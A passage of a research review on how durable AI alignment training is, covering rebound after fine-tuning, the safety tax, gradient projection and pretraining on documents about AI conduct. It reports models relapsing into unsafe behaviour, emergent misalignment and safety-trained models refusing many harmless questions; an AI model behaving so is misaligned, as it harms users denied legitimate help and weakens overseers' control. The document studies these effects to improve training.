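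One result does fit a shortage of capacity. Ji and colleagues compared versions of TinyLlama, a small model, trained on between 0.1 and 3 trillion tokens, and found that rebound increased with the amount of pretraining. A model of fixed size has less unused capacity after longer training. But longer pretraining also gives the pretraining data more weight, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

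### What later work changes

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, reproduced rebound in both directions in newer models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Models trained to be safe became unsafe again after contrary training, and models with emergent misalignment soon behaved normally again after training on harmless answers.

Their theory follows the probability that a model gives an aligned answer, p₊, and the probability that it does not, p₋. Let aᵢ be the probability of token i in the aligned answers and bᵢ its probability in the others. In the simplest version of the theory, the force that pushes the model back is proportional to

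−p₊ × Σ aᵢ² + p₋ × Σ bᵢ².

The sums are large when answers nearly always use the same tokens. Suppose a model gives aligned answers 90 percent of the time, and its other answers are spread evenly over ten tokens. If every aligned answer begins with the same token, the force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If the aligned answers are also spread evenly over ten tokens, the force is −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08, about a tenth as strong.

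To test this, Huang, Chen and Dong built four sets of safety examples, ranging from a single fixed refusal to answers in many styles. Models trained on the more varied sets became safer and lost their safety more slowly during later training, even when that training was unrelated to safety. Developers can therefore make alignment last longer by varying the examples, without using a larger model. The researchers could not measure the forces directly in models of this size, so the experiments test only the theory's qualitative predictions.

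They also found that training leaves traces after it is reversed. They trained models for different lengths of time, reversed the training until all the models were near their original score, and then repeated the first training. Models that had trained longer the first time relearned faster. A pull toward pretraining does not explain this difference, since the models had returned to about the same behaviour. The difference also suggests that the later training did not need the room that the earlier training used, or it would have overwritten these traces. Unlearned facts also return quickly, perhaps for a similar reason.

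Reversal also depends on which examples a model is trained on. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies the idea of elasticity to individual examples and argues that those furthest from the aligned model's own predictions contribute most to reversal. If so, developers could protect alignment during later training by leaving those examples out.

### The alignment tax

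The alignment tax, also called the safety tax, is the general ability a model loses when developers train it for safe or preferred behaviour:

tax = score before alignment − score after alignment.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured how safety training affects accuracy in models trained to reason at length before answering. Their main model, s1.1-32B, has 32 billion parameters and gave harmful answers to 60.4 percent of harmful questions. They trained it further on 1,000 safety examples, which contained either short, fixed refusals or refusals that followed long reasoning. The table shows its average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science.

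| Version of the model | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After training on short refusals | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After training on reasoned refusals | 56.3 | 30.8 |

After training on short refusals, the model reasoned worse than it had before any reasoning training. Lack of room can hardly explain so large a loss, because the model could hold 64 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter. Even if each of the 1,000 examples added 1,000 bits, together they would take up less than 0.002 percent of that. Near-identical refusals should add far less. More likely, the training taught the model to skip the long reasoning that its accuracy depended on, or disturbed the weights that produce that reasoning.

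The loss also depended on where the safety examples came from. Another model, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, lost only 1 point on a science test after training on the reasoned refusals, which a related DeepSeek model had written. Huang, Hu and colleagues suggest that examples close to a model's usual way of writing do less damage, though these examples also reduced its harmful answers less.

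### Changing the safety data

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this suggestion in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They prompted a model to rephrase each of its safety training examples, discarded rephrasings that rambled or commented on the task, and trained the model on the result. Its average reasoning accuracy fell from 57.8 percent to 18.5 percent after training on the original short refusals, but only to 48.7 percent after training on the rephrased version. The share of safe answers was similar, at 99.5 percent with the original and 96.3 percent with the rephrased version.

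The gain varied with the dataset, and for one set of safety examples, rephrasing raised accuracy by only 3.4 points. When Xie and colleagues trained a small adapter instead of all the weights, the rephrased refusals brought safe answers to 98.7 percent and left reasoning accuracy at 59.2 percent, slightly above where it started. The model made no measurable sacrifice in reasoning in this test, although *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a sacrifice that safety training inevitably makes.

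Training on ten examples raised the share of safe answers from 38 percent to between 88 and 98 percent, depending on the dataset, but the resulting models also refused many harmless questions. A model trained on ten harmful requests from one dataset answered only 44 percent of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. A model trained on all 959 examples in that dataset, which includes both harmful and harmless requests, answered 81 percent. The models needed more examples, or more varied ones, to learn when to refuse.

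### Steering the updates

Gradient projection attacks interference directly. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a loss fastest, so training steps go the opposite way. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, compute gradients on small samples of general material as well as on the safety examples. To a first approximation, a change Δθ to the weights alters the loss on general material by

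g · Δθ,

where g is the gradient on that material. The loss stays the same if Δθ is perpendicular to g. Before each step, the method therefore removes from the safety gradient any part that lies along the general gradients:

new gradient = g_safe − U(Uᵀ g_safe),

where the columns of U are perpendicular directions that span the general gradients. The researchers recompute these directions every few steps because they change as the weights move.

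The table shows instruction-following and general knowledge (MMLU) scores for three Qwen2.5 models, which already followed instructions before the safety training.

| Parameters | Test | Before | Safety training | Safety training with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Instructions | 22.6 | 17.2 | 23.8 |
| 3 billion | Instructions | 54.7 | 51.4 | 54.0 |
| 7 billion | Instructions | 64.3 | 57.3 | 63.0 |
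| 0.5 billion | MMLU | 37.1 | 36.6 | 38.0 |
| 3 billion | MMLU | 65.4 | 63.1 | 63.9 |
| 7 billion | MMLU | 73.5 | 72.0 | 73.2 |

Projection prevented all of the loss in instruction following in the smallest model and about four-fifths of it in the other two. Scores for resisting harmful requests were only 1 to 3 points lower than with ordinary safety training. Even the smallest model, which should have been the most likely to run out of capacity, could hold both the new behaviour and the old ability.

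The method protects only what the samples of general material cover. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues used a sample about truthfulness alone, the 7-billion-parameter model kept its accuracy on short factual questions but got worse at following instructions. Its resistance to misleading changes in wording fell from 77.6 to about 70 after supervised safety training, with or without projection. The researchers describe interference as only one source of the tax.

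*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines projection with reinforcement learning on a mixture of safety and reasoning tasks. The method changes the safety gradient only when the safety and reasoning gradients conflict. Across models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, average safety scores rose from 31–66 to 83–94, while average scores on mathematics, programming and general knowledge changed by less than 2 points.

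These averages overstate how much projection achieves. The training included reasoning problems, which could offset some of the damage. Without projection, the 7-billion-parameter model still scored 90.6 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 93.1 percent with it. Even with the full method, this model's score on one programming test fell from 39.8 to 33.7 percent. Sun, Liu and colleagues also trained a 671-billion-parameter model, but the only general score they report for it is MMLU, which fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

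### What a smaller tax implies

If a model of the same size can learn the new behaviour and still keep an ability that ordinary safety training damages, lack of room did not cause that part of the damage. At least one setting of the model's parameters allows both, and ordinary training did not reach it.

The argument doesn't cover abilities that nobody tested. A full model could learn the new behaviour by overwriting content that barely affects the general gradients. Rare facts are the most likely to be overwritten, because they add so little to the average loss. The general samples would contain few of them, and most standard tests would not show that they were missing. So the model could still lose a few rare facts, even where projection seems to preserve its general abilities.

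### Does the tax shrink as models grow?

Some earlier work suggests that values and knowledge compete for capacity. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews a result in which training on human feedback reduced the abilities of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but improved those of models with 13 and 52 billion. A shortage of capacity would explain this pattern, but so would interference that weakens as models get larger.

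The newer results are less regular. In the table above, the largest model lost the most points on instruction following. Other studies measure how safe models are rather than how much capability they lose when made safer. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) finds no consistent relation between size and safety, and in most open model families it finds that larger models are more vulnerable to attack. *aiXamine* (2026) attributes most differences in safety to how developers align a model, though it suggests that very small models may lack the capacity to generalize safety principles fully.

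Canale also measured how much training it takes to correct a model's behaviour, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The computing needed to correct risky stated dispositions grew as parameter count to the power 0.48, so a model 144 times larger needed about 11 times as much. The computing needed to correct false answers hardly changed with size. Both amounts grew more slowly than model size, although the trends steepened among the largest models. The result for sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, was too uncertain to classify. These figures measure training effort, which can fall for many reasons besides spare capacity.

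### Adding documents about AI to pretraining

If models tend to return to their pretraining behaviour, developers might get more lasting results by changing the pretraining data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. They generated millions of documents, including news articles, textbook chapters and stories, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. These made up about 1 percent of one model's training data. Another model received documents in which the AI acts badly, and a third trained on data with most discussion of AI filtered out.

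Each test question described a situation and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. Some questions used situations that also appeared in the documents, while others came from textbooks that the researchers had kept out of the documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

| Training data | Situations in the documents (%) | Situations kept out (%) |
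|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about bad conduct added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about good conduct added | 9 | 6 |

The effect of the good examples carried over to the new situations, but the effect of the bad ones did not. The effect of the good examples also lasted through post-training. When both models had the same post-training and were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the good examples chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. But choosing between two described actions is much easier than acting well in a long task, and Tice and colleagues found that the documents did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

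The timing of the documents complicates the idea that values are fragile because they make up little of the training data. In another version, the researchers added 500 million tokens of good examples during the last billion tokens of training, about 0.1 percent of all the model's training data and a tenth of the earlier share. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent when the documents appeared throughout training. The share of value examples in a model's recent training seems to matter too, whereas the spring comparison would suggest that only their share of the total does.

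The added documents modestly lowered average scores on seven tests of ability, from 49 percent to between 45 and 47 percent after post-training. At 2 bits per parameter, these models could store about one bit per 40 training tokens, so competition for capacity was possible. If the documents had displaced rare facts, accuracy on PopQA's factual questions should have dropped. It stayed at 10 to 11 percent, but a decline would be hard to detect with scores that low.

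MMLU scores fell from 53 to 47 percent when the documents appeared only at the end of training. Such a large drop from so little text looks more like interference than displacement. It may also be partly due to chance, since Tice and colleagues could train each version only once.

### Which value training carries over

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) compared kinds of value training on older Claude models. Training a model on cases much like those in a test of misbehaviour improved its score on that test, but not its conduct in separate audits. Training it to advise people who face ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice differs from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on documents that explain how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and why also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave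 well.

This is the clearest evidence for narrow generalization. The failure in the audits came from what the examples taught, since other examples worked better. A shortage of capacity would not explain why advice about dilemmas would work better than direct practice on the kind of case in the test. The documents Tice and colleagues used also often include the AI's reasons for rejecting the worse action, which may help explain why the documents' effect carried over to new situations.

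### Comparing the explanations

The table shows how each result bears on the four explanations. A dash means that the explanation makes no clear prediction.

| Result | Shortage of capacity | Interference | Small weight in the data | Narrow generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebound is faster in larger models | against | against | – | – |
| Rebound grows with more pretraining | for | – | for | – |
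| Varied safety examples last longer | against | – | – | for |
| Projection reduces the tax | against | for | – | – |
| Rephrased safety examples reduce the tax | against | for | – | – |
| A few late documents work almost as well as many | – | – | against | – |
| Advice and reasons carry over better than direct practice | – | – | – | for |

Interference best explains the alignment tax, and narrow generalization best explains why values fail in unfamiliar situations. The share of value examples in the data probably contributes to rebound, but recent training matters more than the simple theory predicts. The evidence for a shortage of capacity is the weakest, partly because almost none of these experiments checked whether the model had reached its capacity.

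No study found so far measures values and facts together in a model trained to saturation. Researchers could start by training a 10-million-parameter model on invented biographies until it can store no more. At 2 bits per parameter, it would hold about 350,000 biographies. They could then add a general principle of conduct with 10,000 arbitrary exceptions while continuing to train on the biographies. At 8 bits each, the exceptions would take up 80,000 bits, so the full model should lose the equivalent of about 1,400 biographies, or 0.4 percent, while a half-empty model of the same size should lose none.

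The mixed training distinguishes between the two main explanations, interference and competition for room. If the new material only interferes with the biographies, the model should recover them as training continues, but if it competes with them for room, the loss should remain. The expected loss is so small that an ordinary test of a few thousand questions would probably miss it, so researchers would need to measure it in bits.
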